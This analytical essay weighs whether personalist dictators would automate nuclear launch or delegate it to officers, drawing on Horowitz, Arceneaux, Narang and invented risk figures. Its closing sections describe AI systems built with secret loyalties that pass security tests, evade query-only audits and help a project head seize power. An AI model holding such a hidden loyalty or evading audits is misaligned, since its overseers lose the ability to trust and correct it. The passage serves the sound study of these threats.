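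In a shorter version of the article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Johnson adds that a regime that believed its survival was at stake would find automation more appealing, because it would hope to protect itself from both internal and external threats. His historical example is VRYAN, a Soviet computer program meant to warn the leadership of an American surprise attack. That example concerns fear of the United States rather than fear of a coup, and no general lost any power to the program.

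VRYAN, however, reveals a weakness in the loyalty argument. Horowitz and colleagues recount that Soviet intelligence officers tended to submit information that agreed with what the leadership already believed about American intentions, and the program's assessments then reinforced those beliefs. A computer does not free a dictator from yes-men if they supply its data. A dead hand that relies on seismometers is less exposed to this problem than one that relies on reports from officials.

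### What the machine would do

Neither Johnson nor Horowitz and colleagues specify which step they expect a frightened ruler to automate, and the argument is much stronger for some steps than for others.

A crewless vehicle is a case of automated launch if its software can fire without the ruler's order when the radio fails. If it fires only when his order arrives, it is automated order transmission with no crew to receive the order. Horowitz and colleagues write that leaders who send a crewless vehicle on patrol have in effect delegated the decision to start a nuclear war to some combination of the communications link and the onboard software. Their phrase about trusted agents keeping control fits a vehicle that waits for an order far better than one that can fire without one.

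Johnson thinks it unlikely that commanders would knowingly give machines authority over launch platforms, missiles or the nuclear command system. He expects AI to spread as decision support, meaning software that analyses information and helps people choose. So when he says that automation could help an authoritarian state keep control centralised, he probably means that the ruler still decides, and machines help him do so with fewer intermediaries.

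The argument is strong if the machine carries the ruler's coded order straight to the launch crews. A launch order normally passes through staff officers, any of whom could delay it, question it or tell someone else about it. The machine would remove their chance to obstruct the ruler without his giving up any of his own authority. Johnson notes that better communications could create "tactical generals", senior commanders who direct field units from far away, and he leaves open whether armies would fight better as a result. A ruler who already insists that headquarters make even tactical decisions would probably not mind if his army fought somewhat worse.

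But order transmission appeals to governments of every kind. The United States introduced an automated system for sending launch messages in 1968. A person had to start it, but it could then deliver the message even if an enemy had since destroyed the command centres. A dictator who buys something similar may simply want his orders to arrive. The ruler must also be alive to give the order or have recorded it beforehand, so order transmission alone does not solve the problem of a decapitation strike.

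An automated transfer of authority partly solves this problem. The duty officers have no codes in ordinary times, so they have nothing to offer a plotter and little to bargain with. The ruler can choose junior men without followers in the army, keep them under watch and replace them often. They gain power only when the machine's conditions are met, by which time he is supposed to be dead. This arrangement best fits the idea of a few trusted agents, at least for what happens after his death.

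Once the duty officers have the codes, though, they can refuse to fire for the same reasons as any general, and they may be frightened lieutenants. Plotters could still try to unlock the weapons by cutting the ruler's communications.

The loyalty argument concerns officers' ambitions, and the transfer system already keeps the codes from ambitious officers until the ruler is gone. Automated launch adds only the certainty that nobody will refuse to fire. In exchange, the ruler gives up the disobedient lieutenant who might save him from a false alarm. Automated launch therefore makes sense only to a ruler who fears a false alarm in his lifetime less than he fears that his officers will hesitate once he is dead.

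### Obedience and loyalty

A machine without ambitions is safe for the ruler only as long as he controls access to it. A launch system requires only a code, so if plotters capture the ruler and force the code out of him, the system will carry out their orders as reliably as it carried out his, with fewer officers along the way who might hesitate. A loyal bodyguard, by contrast, knows the man he serves and may refuse to work for his murderer.

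*AI-Enabled Coups*, Forethought's analysis of how small groups could use advanced AI to seize power, says that military and government leaders could replace human personnel with AI systems loyal only to them. But this would also let others stage a coup without winning human supporters. The heads of AI projects could build systems that are secretly loyal to them, such as military robots that pass security tests and later carry out a coup. The analysis concerns far more capable systems than a dead hand made of relays and timers. A simple device has fewer places to hide a loyalty, although its builder could still add a hidden way to disable it.

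The ruler has to rely on tests because he cannot see in advance how a general or a machine will act in a real crisis. A general who is plotting a coup will behave loyally until the day it begins, and he can usually recognise a test of his loyalty. Engineers can feed a simple machine false signals as often as they like and watch what it does. The ruler can therefore learn more about the machine than about the general, provided he trusts the engineers.

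He might not believe the results. Horowitz and colleagues describe experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people chose human forecasters over an algorithm even after seeing the algorithm do better. People also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after a mistake. In a survey, troops who direct air strikes from the ground tended to prefer aircraft with a pilot inside, because they felt that a pilot had more "skin in the game". Other military personnel dispute that finding, and it would in any case apply poorly to a dictator, who fears his generals precisely because they have so much at stake.

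People can also trust machines too much once they rely on them. In flight-simulator experiments, participants with very good but imperfect automated aids missed problems that the aids failed to point out, and sometimes followed the aids' advice even when it contradicted their training. A dead hand might go decades without facing the event it was built for, and a ruler could easily take that as proof that it works.

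The ruler might also discount warnings from his generals, who are best placed to give them. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that militaries like to have full control over their weapons, especially those that can cause mass destruction, and so have strong reasons not to hand that control to machines. Horowitz also imagines conflict between cautious militaries and governments in a hurry to adopt AI. In a personalist regime, an automated launch system would reduce the generals' own power, so the ruler can dismiss their objections as self-interest even when they are right about problems with the system's sensors.

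### Whether autocrats want such weapons more

Some research examines whether dictatorships are especially drawn to advanced weapons, but little of it bears on launch authority. CNAS's *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016) considers whether democracies, autocracies or the Islamic State will want AI weapons most, and warns that looking only at wealthy democracies may miss important trends. ScienceBlog's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* reports a statistical study of 29 military technologies in all independent states between 1820 and 2010. The study found that access to modern arms substantially reduced the chance that an authoritarian regime would become democratic, which the researchers attribute to cheaper and more effective suppression of protest.

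That fits the idea that rulers value weapons that let them do more with fewer people. However, the study covers military technology in general, its data end in 2010, and mass protests are a different danger from military coups. Interest in autonomous weapons is also not limited to autocrats. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz says that about 40 militaries, including the American one, have deployed autonomous weapons systems since the early 1980s.

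A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that tests the claim on nuclear forces. Horowitz lists regime type among several factors that could shape how AI affects strategic stability. He also writes that military AI is at such an early stage that it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how better algorithms will affect nuclear stability. Seven years after the original suggestion, the case for it still rests on reasoning about motives.

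A statistical test would be difficult because there are only nine nuclear states, few of them are personalist, and all of them keep their launch arrangements largely secret. The details of a particular system could be more informative. A ruler who mainly feared his generals would automate the steps they control, even if his missiles were safe from foreign attack, and would put his personal guard in charge of the equipment. If he feared a foreign strike more, he would automate whatever the strike was likely to destroy, and might let the regular missile troops run the system. North Korea is the clearest personalist case, but the two motives would be hard to tell apart there, because Kim Jong Un has reason to fear both his generals and a foreign strike, and either fear might lead him to build much the same system.

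## The case that fear of attack matters more than the type of regime

Another way to predict how a dictator will arrange his nuclear forces is to look at the threat from foreign enemies rather than from his own generals. A state that could lose its leader or its arsenal in the first hours of a war has to let other people or machines launch without the leader's order, or accept that it may never retaliate. On this view, the danger of attack determines that choice in any kind of regime. Personal rule can delay when other people gain the means to launch and affect who they are.

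Arceneaux makes the fullest version of the argument in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*. His theory is meant to fill the gap that Feaver's framework leaves when a state fears both its own officers and a foreign enemy. It covers the nuclear states other than the two Cold War superpowers, from France and China to North Korea and apartheid South Africa. Many of them have had small arsenals, little money and weak political institutions, so he doubts that American experience is a good guide to their behavior.

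### Three questions in a fixed order

Arceneaux sorts command systems by when the people who hold the weapons become able to fire them. Under delegative control, they can fire them in peacetime, because the weapons are complete and have either no locks or locks the holders can open themselves. Under conditional control, the leadership keeps warheads and missiles apart in peacetime, then assembles them early in a crisis and hands usable weapons to commanders. Under assertive control, the leadership waits until late in a crisis to do so, perhaps until after heavy fighting.

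Conditional control creates its own danger when a state switches from peacetime to crisis arrangements. An enemy that sees warheads moving towards missiles may conclude that an attack is coming and strike first. The leadership is also bringing officers into nuclear decisions just when people are most likely to misread one another.

Arceneaux predicts which system a state will choose by asking up to three questions. The first is whether the state has a nearby enemy with much stronger conventional forces. The enemy's army must be able to cross the border easily, so a mountain range or a wide stretch of water can make the answer no. Because such an enemy could overrun territory very quickly, the weaker state has to threaten nuclear use early in a war, and the threat is more believable if officers near the front can carry it out. During the Cold War, France gave its First Army tactical nuclear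 weapons and the ability to use them, so that the Soviet Union could not hope for even a limited victory. Arceneaux concludes that a state with an enemy like this cannot choose assertive control.

He then asks whether the regime faces serious threats at home, such as a coup, an armed rebellion or mass protests. These threats lead rulers to keep central control of the weapons, because it denies rivals a source of power, reserves the bomb's prestige for the ruler, and keeps the arsenal away from those who threaten him. A state with a stronger neighbour and a secure government will choose delegative control. If its government is also threatened at home, it will compromise on conditional control. If the only threats are at home, it will choose assertive control.

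The military's autonomy matters only when a state has neither problem. Officers generally want to control their own weapons, and they tend to do so where they choose their own senior commanders and write their own doctrine, which makes control delegative. Where politicians make those decisions, control is assertive.

### India, Pakistan and Britain

India has fought both China and Pakistan, but Arceneaux argues that neither could overrun it. Mountains protect the Chinese border, and India's forces outnumber Pakistan's. Nobody threatens to overthrow the government, so the outcome depends on how much autonomy the army has, and it has little. Soon after independence, politicians abolished the post of commander-in-chief. The prime minister's office must separately approve arming the weapons, dispersing them, fitting them to missiles or aircraft, and releasing them to the military. Arun Prakash,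 a retired admiral, told Arceneaux that politicians feared giving the armed forces leverage against civilian rule. That sounds like fear of a threat at home, which the theory treats separately, but it predicts assertive control either way.

Pakistan faces a kind of enemy that India does not. It lost its eastern half in the 1971 war, and its main cities and roads lie near the Indian border. After both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, India spent an average of about $44 billion a year on its forces and Pakistan about $8 billion. Pakistan also has serious trouble at home, with terrorists and a history of coups. Arceneaux's theory therefore predicts conditional control, and he finds it. In peacetime the army keeps warheads partly disassembled, with the parts probably no more than ten kilometres apart. Locks on the weapons require a twelve-character code, but technicians at the bases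 can probably bypass them. A commander who lost contact with headquarters in a war could therefore probably still fire.

In Britain, the Channel and NATO's armies kept Soviet forces at a distance and the political system was stable, so the outcome again depended on how much autonomy military officers had, and British officers had a lot. In 1954 the chiefs of staff told Bomber Command that it could mobilise its nuclear force before civilians had authorised it. Today each prime minister writes a "letter of last resort", kept in a safe aboard each missile submarine, which tells the commander what to do if he cannot reach the political leadership.

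Arceneaux reports that the theory correctly predicts nine of ten cases, or eight of nine without North Korea, for which the evidence is thin. This record improves on Feaver's proposition about stable and volatile relations, which failed in both India and Pakistan. But some of the correct predictions depend on judgement. If Arceneaux had counted China, which defeated India in 1962, as a nearby and stronger enemy, his theory would have wrongly predicted delegative control for India.

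Of the three countries, Pakistan is the closest to the case of a personalist ruler with enemies at home and abroad. But a Pakistani general who gives a missile to a brigade is trusting his own institution, while a personalist ruler would be trusting one he has spent years weakening.

Arceneaux also rejects the idea that states delegate because an enemy could destroy their arsenals. India borders two countries that could quickly hit its forces with nuclear weapons, yet it keeps assertive control. British officers already had the means to fire nuclear weapons when politicians began to worry that a Soviet strike would catch the bombers on the ground, and they kept it after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 2015 Khalid Kidwai, the general who had run Pakistan's nuclear planning staff, described the short-range Nasr missile as a response to Indian ideas about a limited conventional war. In this theory,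 then, fear of attack mostly means fear of invasion, not a ruler's fear that a missile will kill him in his bunker.

### What the theory implies for a personalist ruler

Personalism affects two of Arceneaux's variables, though it is not one of them. A personalist regime is especially exposed to coups, which count as a domestic threat, and its ruler controls promotions, so the military has little autonomy. Applying the theory to such a regime gives four predictions.

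| Nearby, stronger enemy? | Serious threat at home? | Prediction for a personalist regime |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Assertive control, because the military has little autonomy |
| No | Yes | Assertive control |
| Yes | No | Delegative control |
| Yes | Yes | Conditional control |

Whether or not he fears a coup, a ruler keeps control of nuclear launches unless he has a stronger enemy nearby. If he does, he has to give up some control, and his fear of a coup affects only how soon he does it.

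The prediction that a ruler who is safe at home would adopt delegative control is hard to believe. He may be safe because no officer has the means to challenge him, and handing out usable missiles in peacetime would give some officers those means. Arceneaux treats the threat at home as a given that leaders respond to, but a personalist ruler partly creates his own safety by the way he controls the army. He, too, seems more likely to wait for a crisis before delegating.

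Conditional control is attractive to a ruler who fears both a coup and an invasion. If he expects one serious crisis in ten years, lasting a month, his officers would hold usable weapons for only that month, compared with all 120 months under delegative control. He would remain exposed to a surprise strike in the other 119, but he may think an attack without a preceding crisis unlikely. However, his officers would hold the weapons during the crisis, when they have the most reason to get rid of him.

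Arceneaux expects North Korea to use conditional control. In 2023 he put Russia in the same category and China in the assertive one. All three countries appear on lists of personalist regimes, so that label cannot explain why they differ. The threats they face might explain it, since Russia and North Korea face stronger conventional forces, while Narang describes China as lacking a severe conventional threat to its existence. The comparison is imperfect because China is the most doubtful of the three as a personalist regime, and Arceneaux built his theory for states with far smaller arsenals than Russia's.

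### When, and for which weapons

Narang also thinks that timing is what matters, though he and Arceneaux did not reach this view entirely independently, since Narang sat on Arceneaux's dissertation committee. Narang used the labels "assertive" and "delegative" in earlier work but grew uneasy with them. Every state hands over the means to fire at some point, so a label that describes an arsenal in peacetime may not describe it well a week into a war.

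Narang argues that states that delegate in peacetime are either very confident or very frightened. The United States was confident because it trusted its procedures and officers. A frightened state would delegate because it expected its communications to fail almost at once. Narang thinks Pakistan may briefly have done this after its 1998 tests, when it fought India in the Kargil War without a dedicated nuclear command network. He believes Pakistan and North Korea now delegate early in a crisis.

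Other states wait longer. Israel during much of the Cold War, and South Africa in the 1980s, apparently planned to reveal or test a nuclear weapon if they were losing a war, so that the United States would step in. That might have involved handing very little to the armed forces. China waits longest. It reportedly rehearses assembling and releasing its weapons after a nuclear attack, and it accepts the risk that damage to its command system would prevent their use.

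A state can also make different choices for different weapons. Narang expects the crews of Pakistan's Nasr batteries to be able to fire their missiles once they leave their garrisons, because Indian troops might soon overrun them or cut their communications. Narang warns that each brigadier with a Nasr battery might then set his own red line, deciding for himself whether the Indian advance threatened the survival of the state. Headquarters could keep control of the long-range missiles for longer because they are based deeper inside the country. A nuclear-armed submarine would probably have to sail with everything its crew needed to launch.

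A personalist ruler could use the same flexibility to limit the danger from his officers. He could give border units short-range missiles that could not reach the capital, and keep the long-range ones under his guard. This would help against an invasion but much less against a decapitation strike, because launching the missiles that could reach the enemy's cities would still depend on him.

Narang links when a state delegates the ability to fire to what its weapons are for and how far its leader trusts his communications. Arceneaux objects that India and Britain both plan to use their weapons late, yet Britain passes down the means to fire in peacetime and India does not. The Indian case may be less settled, because Narang suspects India might now delegate earlier than it used to.

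The point about communications is the more useful one for a dictator. Narang mentions rumours that North Korea once relied on its mobile phone network to reach its nuclear forces. An enemy could probably jam that network as soon as a crisis began. A ruler with such fragile links would have to hand over the means to fire before the links failed, even if he did not expect an invasion.

### Doubts about retaliation and the use of AI

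Horowitz argues that the less confident a nuclear state is in its second-strike capability, the more likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways in its nuclear forces. AI may offer speed, or vehicles that can stay on patrol for months, but with some loss of reliability. A state that thinks one strike might disarm it could decide that an unreliable system is better than none, while a state that is sure it can retaliate has little reason to accept the lower reliability.

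Horowitz suggests this may be one reason senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI into core nuclear functions. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be "relatively more tempted" by automation. Russia's interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers is harder to explain this way, since Russia has a very large arsenal. Horowitz attributes it to Russia's weaker conventional forces, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. This explanation brings him closer to Arceneaux, but it adds a second kind of fear to his theory.

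An enemy's AI could further reduce a state's confidence that it can retaliate. Drones might follow mobile missile launchers, and sensor networks might detect submarines as they pass through narrow waters. Horowitz doubts that such tracking would make a disarming strike easy, because a launcher can move after a drone finds it and before a missile arrives. This may not reassure a frightened ruler. Horowitz expects states that doubt their ability to retaliate to be less willing to sign an agreement keeping launch decisions under human control, since they might think an automatic trigger is worth the risk.

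Horowitz treats regime type as a separate influence. He thinks autocrats might accept more risk from AI in their nuclear forces than other leaders would, because they fear that soldiers would refuse an order to fire, and automation would leave fewer soldiers to refuse. He writes that autocrats also have a reason to be wary of AI, since they want to keep the use of force in their own hands rather than delegate it to machines.

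In Arceneaux's theory, fear of invasion pushes a ruler to hand weapons to his officers while fear of a coup holds him back, so he compromises on conditional control. In Horowitz's account, both fears make automation more attractive. If he is right, North Korea should be among the states most drawn to it, but we could not tell from its behaviour which fear was responsible. A democracy that doubted its second-strike capability, or a dictator who was confident of his, would be a better test, but Horowitz offers no evidence from such a case. He says the effect of second-strike confidence is an empirical question that the coming years should help to answer.

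Rulers who fear coups often keep several armed forces to balance one another, and running robotic units from a few central command posts would weaken that balance. Horowitz notes that Leninist regimes such as China tend not to set their forces against each other in this way, so they should have even more reason to centralise control through AI. A party dictatorship might therefore adopt automation more readily than a personalist ruler, who would worry about whichever guard unit ran the command post.

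### People or a machine

In all three outcomes that Arceneaux's theory predicts, the ability to fire passes to people rather than machines. He assumes that soldiers must deliver the weapons. He does not consider automated launch, which would remove the need for soldiers, at least at the moment of firing.

Under his main explanation for early delegation, a ruler also has little reason to build a dead hand, whether a person or a machine takes the last step. Suppose an enemy army crosses the border and takes a province in three days. The ruler is alive and in contact with his headquarters, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon. A dead hand would do nothing, because it is triggered by signs that the leadership is gone. A battery commander near the front could fire on the advancing columns, and the enemy would know this before invading. Engineers could in principle build a machine that fired when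 troops crossed a line, but it would have to distinguish an invasion from a raid or an exercise, and a mistake would start a nuclear war while the ruler was still alive to suffer the consequences.

A machine makes more sense against decapitation, although people can deal with that too. Britain solved the problem with a letter in a safe and a crew able to act on it. Horowitz himself lists pre-delegation and launching on warning of an attack among the ways states might respond to faster conventional wars. Narang says Kim Jong Un could reasonably adopt a "dead-hand strategy" because he might lose contact with his rocket force very early. But Narang does not specify whether a person or a machine would take the last step, and he predicts that Kim would almost certainly delegate early.

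Horowitz comes closest to predicting that a state would give a machine launch authority, but the temptation he describes covers many uses of AI. A frightened state could use AI to detect incoming missiles and still leave the launch decision entirely to the ruler. Horowitz says militaries that feared decapitation might in theory consider fully automating even their early warning, but he thinks they probably would not, because they increasingly understand how such systems fail.

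A machine that passes on launch authority cannot carry a warhead from a depot to a missile. If the ruler keeps warheads and missiles apart in peacetime, soldiers will have to put them together before the machine can be of any use, and they will then be holding complete weapons. The machine adds to the ruler's control only if the weapons have locks that these soldiers cannot open without it, because otherwise they could launch without authorization. Pakistan's locks probably would not meet that standard, and Arceneaux finds no evidence that North Korea has any.

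With good locks, a ruler could assemble his weapons early in a crisis and still keep his officers from firing them until the machine determined that he was gone. But the appeal of this arrangement depends on how much he trusts his officers. A leader who feared attack just as much but trusted his officers could give them the codes at the start of the crisis, and would have one fewer machine that might fail.

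## Does a machine free the ruler from depending on people?

The loyalty argument for machines leaves out the new people a ruler would have to worry about after replacing a general with a machine. The people who design, build and maintain the machine will understand it better than the ruler does, and they can interfere with a launch without being in the chain of command.

### The people behind the machine

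If a dead hand's last step is automatic, the ruler can say that he wants retaliation if a foreign enemy kills him, but engineers have to turn that wish into rules. They decide how many hours of silence count as his death, how strong a shock counts as a nuclear explosion, and what happens when two instruments give conflicting readings. He may approve a summary of the rules, but he probably could not read the circuit diagram or tell an honest mistake in it from a deliberate one.

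The people who install the sensors know where each one is and what signal would fool it. Communications staff maintain the links that tell the machine whether the ruler is alive, and cutting those could help set off a launch. They also maintain the links that carry the machine's commands to the missiles, so they could prevent a launch by cutting them.

Someone also has to hold the key that turns the system on in a crisis and off afterwards. If only the ruler has it, a surprise attack may kill him before he uses it, but if an aide has a copy, the aide can switch the system off.

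Perimeter, the Soviet system in which duty officers by most accounts took the last step, shows why an off-switch is a problem for a personalist ruler. As Horowitz and colleagues describe it, once someone had activated the system and it had sensed a nuclear explosion, it checked for communications with the General Staff, the high command of the armed forces. It passed launch authority to the duty officers only if no order to halt arrived within a set time, between about 15 minutes and an hour. A personalist ruler who copied this design would let the officers he fears most cancel his retaliation. If he denied them that power, nobody outside the duty officers' bunker could stop a mistaken launch.

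Making the machine reliable takes even more people. Horowitz and colleagues mention that NASA reduced the errors in its space shuttle software to zero, but only through the labour-intensive work of teams of engineers. The shuttle had about 500,000 lines of code, while the F-35 fighter has more than 20 million. A dead hand made of relays and timers would be far simpler than either, so a small team might get it right. Even then, the ruler would want a second team to check the work, and its members would learn how to defeat the system.

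### Engineers compared with generals

An engineer commands no troops and could not plausibly take over the country, whereas a general with usable missiles has troops as well. The ruler can also house the whole engineering team in a closed compound, pay them well and keep their families nearby. For a ruler who mainly fears losing office, a few dependent specialists are less dangerous than a missile commander.

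Engineers are also harder to watch than generals. A ruler who came up through the security services knows to look for a general who meets other commanders and finds reasons to move his units. A disloyal engineer can tamper with the system alone in an afternoon, years before anyone benefits from it. Testing the system helps only if honest people run the tests. If only one engineer understands the system, the ruler cannot easily dismiss him.

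An engineer acting alone could mostly just sabotage the system. This would leave the ruler in power but unprotected, and he would not know it, because a disabled dead hand looks the same as a working one until someone needs it. He might then take risks abroad, believing that an enemy would not dare to kill him. It would be worse if an engineer sold a general a way into the system, because the general would gain the control over nuclear weapons that the machine was supposed to deny him. To prevent this, the ruler needs security officers to keep engineers and generals apart, and those officers have to be loyal too.

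The ruler could coup-proof the engineers as he did the army, by splitting the work so that no team understands the whole system. But teams that cannot talk to each other build worse machines. Horowitz and colleagues recount that in 2007 a software fault made eight American F-22 fighters lose their navigation, fuel systems and some communications when they crossed the International Date Line. Faults like that come from circumstances nobody thought to check, and they are easier to find when the people who wrote different parts of the software can question each other. Horowitz and colleagues also cite research suggesting that an organisation's ability to judge risks and field reliable systems depends at least as much on how it works as on its technology. A regime that keeps its officers from sharing information freely, as Talmadge describes, starts at a disadvantage.

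### What silence means

Even loyal and competent engineers would have to find a way for the machine to detect when it should act. It is supposed to act when a foreign strike has killed the ruler, but it cannot observe that directly. It has to rely on instrument readings and on whether signals arrive, and quite different events can produce the same evidence.

The simplest design would have the ruler confirm at fixed intervals that he is alive. Suppose, using invented figures, that he does so every six hours and that one confirmation in 10,000 fails for an innocent reason such as a broken cable. He would send 1,460 confirmations a year, so the chance that at least one fails is about 14 per cent in a year and 77 per cent in ten years. A machine that launched after a single missed signal would probably start an accidental nuclear war within ten years. The designers could make it wait for several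 missed signals in a row, but one broken cable could block them all.

More conditions help, up to a point. The table shows what a machine might register in five situations.

| Event | Ruler's signal | Nuclear explosion on home territory | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear strike kills the ruler | Stops | Yes | Probably silent |
| A conventional missile kills the ruler | Stops | No | May answer |
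| Plotters seize the palace | Stops, or the plotters send it | No | Answers, perhaps for the plotters |
| The ruler dies in his sleep | Stops | No | Answers |
| A main cable breaks | Stops | No | May appear silent |

If the system can launch only after a nuclear explosion, a coup, the ruler's natural death or a broken cable won't trigger it. But neither will a conventional missile, so the system would ignore a precise strike on the ruler's bunker, even if that is the attack he fears. If he instead lets lost contact with headquarters count as the trigger, the system would respond to some conventional attacks, but a cable fault that cuts off both him and his headquarters could also launch the missiles. This is the always/never dilemma again, and the engineers have to settle it years in advance.

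Predicting an attack is harder than detecting an explosion because, as Horowitz and colleagues note, the analysts who write the system's rules may not know what signs to look for. A dead hand that waits for an explosion can measure light, radiation, tremors and air pressure, but these measurements don't identify the attacker or establish whether the ruler is dead.

Even good instruments can mislead. In 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, later said that the system reported its highest level of confidence while a large red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike". He put the odds of a real attack at about even but reported a malfunction, which was correct. Horowitz and colleagues point out that the satellites had measured only a flash, and that a screen reading "flash"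 would have been less misleading. If the last step were automatic, no officer would be there to doubt the system's conclusion.

Requiring a human to take the last step would restore some of that protection, but probably less than one might expect. In an automated transfer of authority, the duty officers would learn that the ruler was gone from the same machine that gave them the codes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had final authority over firing, but army investigators found that excessive trust in the automated system was a factor. Officers in a dictator's bunker would have another reason to act on what the machine told them, because if they waited and the attack turned out to be real, the regime's survivors might well treat them as traitors.

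### Tying the missiles to the ruler's life

A ruler might try to exploit this confusion. He could tell his inner circle that the missiles will fire at a foreign enemy if he dies for any reason, including a coup. The enemy would presumably strike back at the capital, so anyone who killed the ruler would probably die too.

The threat works only if plotters believe it. Horowitz and colleagues note that a state would struggle to prove to an enemy that it had automated its response, because the automation is in software that nobody can see working before a war. They compare it to a game of chicken in which a driver tears out his steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window. A ruler has the same difficulty convincing his own generals, and anything more he shows them as proof also tells them more about what they would have to disable.

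The plotters would then try to disable the machine first, which makes the plot harder because they need to recruit technicians as well as soldiers. Using the earlier invented figure of an 80 per cent chance of recruiting each group undetected, adding technicians to a plot that already needs four groups lowers the chance of recruiting every group undetected from 41 to about 33 per cent.

However, the threat also gives many more people a reason to help disable the system. An ageing dictator could have a heart attack on any night, and the lives of everyone near a likely target would then depend on his doctors. Ministers who had never thought of overthrowing him might want the system switched off, and foreign governments would pay for it. The technicians, who also live near the targets, could build in a secret way to stop a launch to protect their children, and might not see this as betrayal.

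Plotters could also capture the ruler alive and force him to keep sending his signal, so the threat protects his life better than his office. He may value that protection, but it gives many more people a reason to sabotage his weapons. A system that launches only after a nuclear explosion doesn't protect him against a coup, so plotters have much less reason to tamper with it. If his purpose is retaliation, he does better not to use the same system to deter coups.

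### Putting invented numbers on the choice

Suppose a commander with launch authority has a 1 per cent chance each year of betraying the ruler. Suppose also that a machine with an automatic last step has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of launching by mistake, and that its technicians have a 0.5 per cent chance each year of betraying him. These numbers are invented, because nobody has the data to estimate the real ones. If a yearly chance *p* stays the same, the chance of at least one such event in ten years is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

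| Danger | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The commander betrays the ruler | 1% | 9.6% |
| The machine launches by mistake | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| The technicians betray the ruler | 0.5% | 4.9% |

Most of the danger from the machine comes from people. The technicians account for more than twice as much of that danger as false launches do, even though they are half as likely as the commander to turn on the ruler each year.

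To compare the two arrangements, the ruler has to decide how bad a false launch would be relative to a betrayal. If a betrayal counts as 1, whoever commits it, and a false launch counts as *k*, the machine is better when 4.9 + 2.0*k* is less than 9.6, or when *k* is below about 2.4. A ruler who thinks a false launch is three times as bad as a betrayal should prefer the commander.

A ruler might well consider a false launch worse than a betrayal. A deposed ruler sometimes lives on in exile or in prison, but a false launch would probably bring a nuclear reply that killed him, his family and much of his country. Suppose that he cares only about staying alive and that a false launch would certainly kill him. The machine then improves his chance of survival only if more than about 42 per cent of betrayals would kill him.

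If every one of these events means the ruler's death, the machine is safer for him than the commander. His chance of dying over the ten years is about 6.8 per cent with the machine and 9.6 per cent with the commander. He could also keep sole control of the launch decision. That removes both risks, although enemies may be more willing to attack a state that cannot retaliate without its leader. Sole control is still safer for him than the machine unless it raises his chance of dying in a foreign attack by about 7 percentage points over the decade, for example from 3 to 10 per cent. Whether it would do so depends on how much the prospect of retaliation deters his enemies.

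The result is sensitive to the assumed probabilities. If close surveillance cut the commander's yearly chance of betrayal to 0.6 per cent, his ten-year chance would fall to 5.8 per cent, and the machine would be the better choice for the ruler only if a false launch were less than half as bad as a betrayal. Splitting up the engineers could also backfire. If it lowered their yearly chance of betrayal from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent but raised the chance of a false launch from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent, the total yearly risk would stay the same, but the break-even value of *k* would drop from 2.4 to 1.7.

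The ruler could leave the machine off except in a crisis. If he turned it on for one month in ten years, and it made mistakes at its usual rate, the chance of a false launch would be about 0.02 per cent. A real crisis would probably bring more false signals than an ordinary month, because enemies jam radios and people damage cables. The technicians would have access to the system throughout the ten years, so most of the 4.9 per cent risk from them would remain. Conditional control would limit a commander's launch authority to the same month, so being able to switch the machine off is not by itself a reason to prefer it to a commander.

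### What more capable AI would change

In this example the ruler would gain most by reducing his dependence on the technicians, and future AI might let him do that. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups observes that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers to do their jobs, which spreads power through society. AI loyal only to the leader would remove that check.

The report does not discuss nuclear launch, but its reasoning applies there too. An AI system that could write the rules, check the code and watch the sensors would do much of the technicians' work, and robots could repair the cables. Forethought is describing systems that surpass the best human experts and can also do physical work. In April 2025 it said these were far beyond the AI of the time, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought them plausible within five or ten years.

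Better AI could also ease the recognition problem. Horowitz and colleagues observe that people can interpret a warning using many kinds of context, while a system with fixed rules has only the indicators its designers chose. An advanced system might notice that foreign news broadcasts were continuing as normal, or that the palace guard had changed its routine. But it would still learn about nuclear attacks from simulations, as Horowitz says of any early-warning algorithm, and it would be less predictable than a fixed rule.

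Its designers would also have to define loyalty. Forethought asks what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what the law requires. A launch system would face a similar problem in a palace coup. If it obeys whoever holds the ruler's office, it will serve a usurper who takes that office. If it obeys the ruler personally, it has to determine whether he is being coerced.

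The system might also be secretly loyal to someone else. Forethought thinks this would most likely be an executive of the project that built the system, but it could be an official, a senior employee or a foreign government. The system could then pass the loyalty on to other systems it helped to design. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, the head of a centralised American AI project seizes power from the president in this way.

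A personalist ruler with a single AI programme would give its head an opportunity to attempt a coup, as Nazim Kzar did when he was Iraq's only security chief. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that no supplier could carry out a coup alone. Rulers keep rival security services for the same reason. But few dictatorships could afford even one leading AI project. A poorer one would have to use foreign models, and so depend on people in another country.

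Secret loyalties look less remote now than in 2025, when Forethought thought it would be very difficult to put one into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, reports that researchers can already train small-scale versions into open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and that these versions escape audits in which the auditor can only question the model. The paper argues that the threat is manageable, partly because a secret loyalty has to favour a particular person or group, which gives investigators something to look for.

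To check a model for a secret loyalty, a ruler has to place a good deal of trust in other people. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded only when they had both the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The team that could only query the model failed. A ruler who wants a serious audit therefore has to open the most sensitive parts of the system to experts whose findings he cannot check himself.

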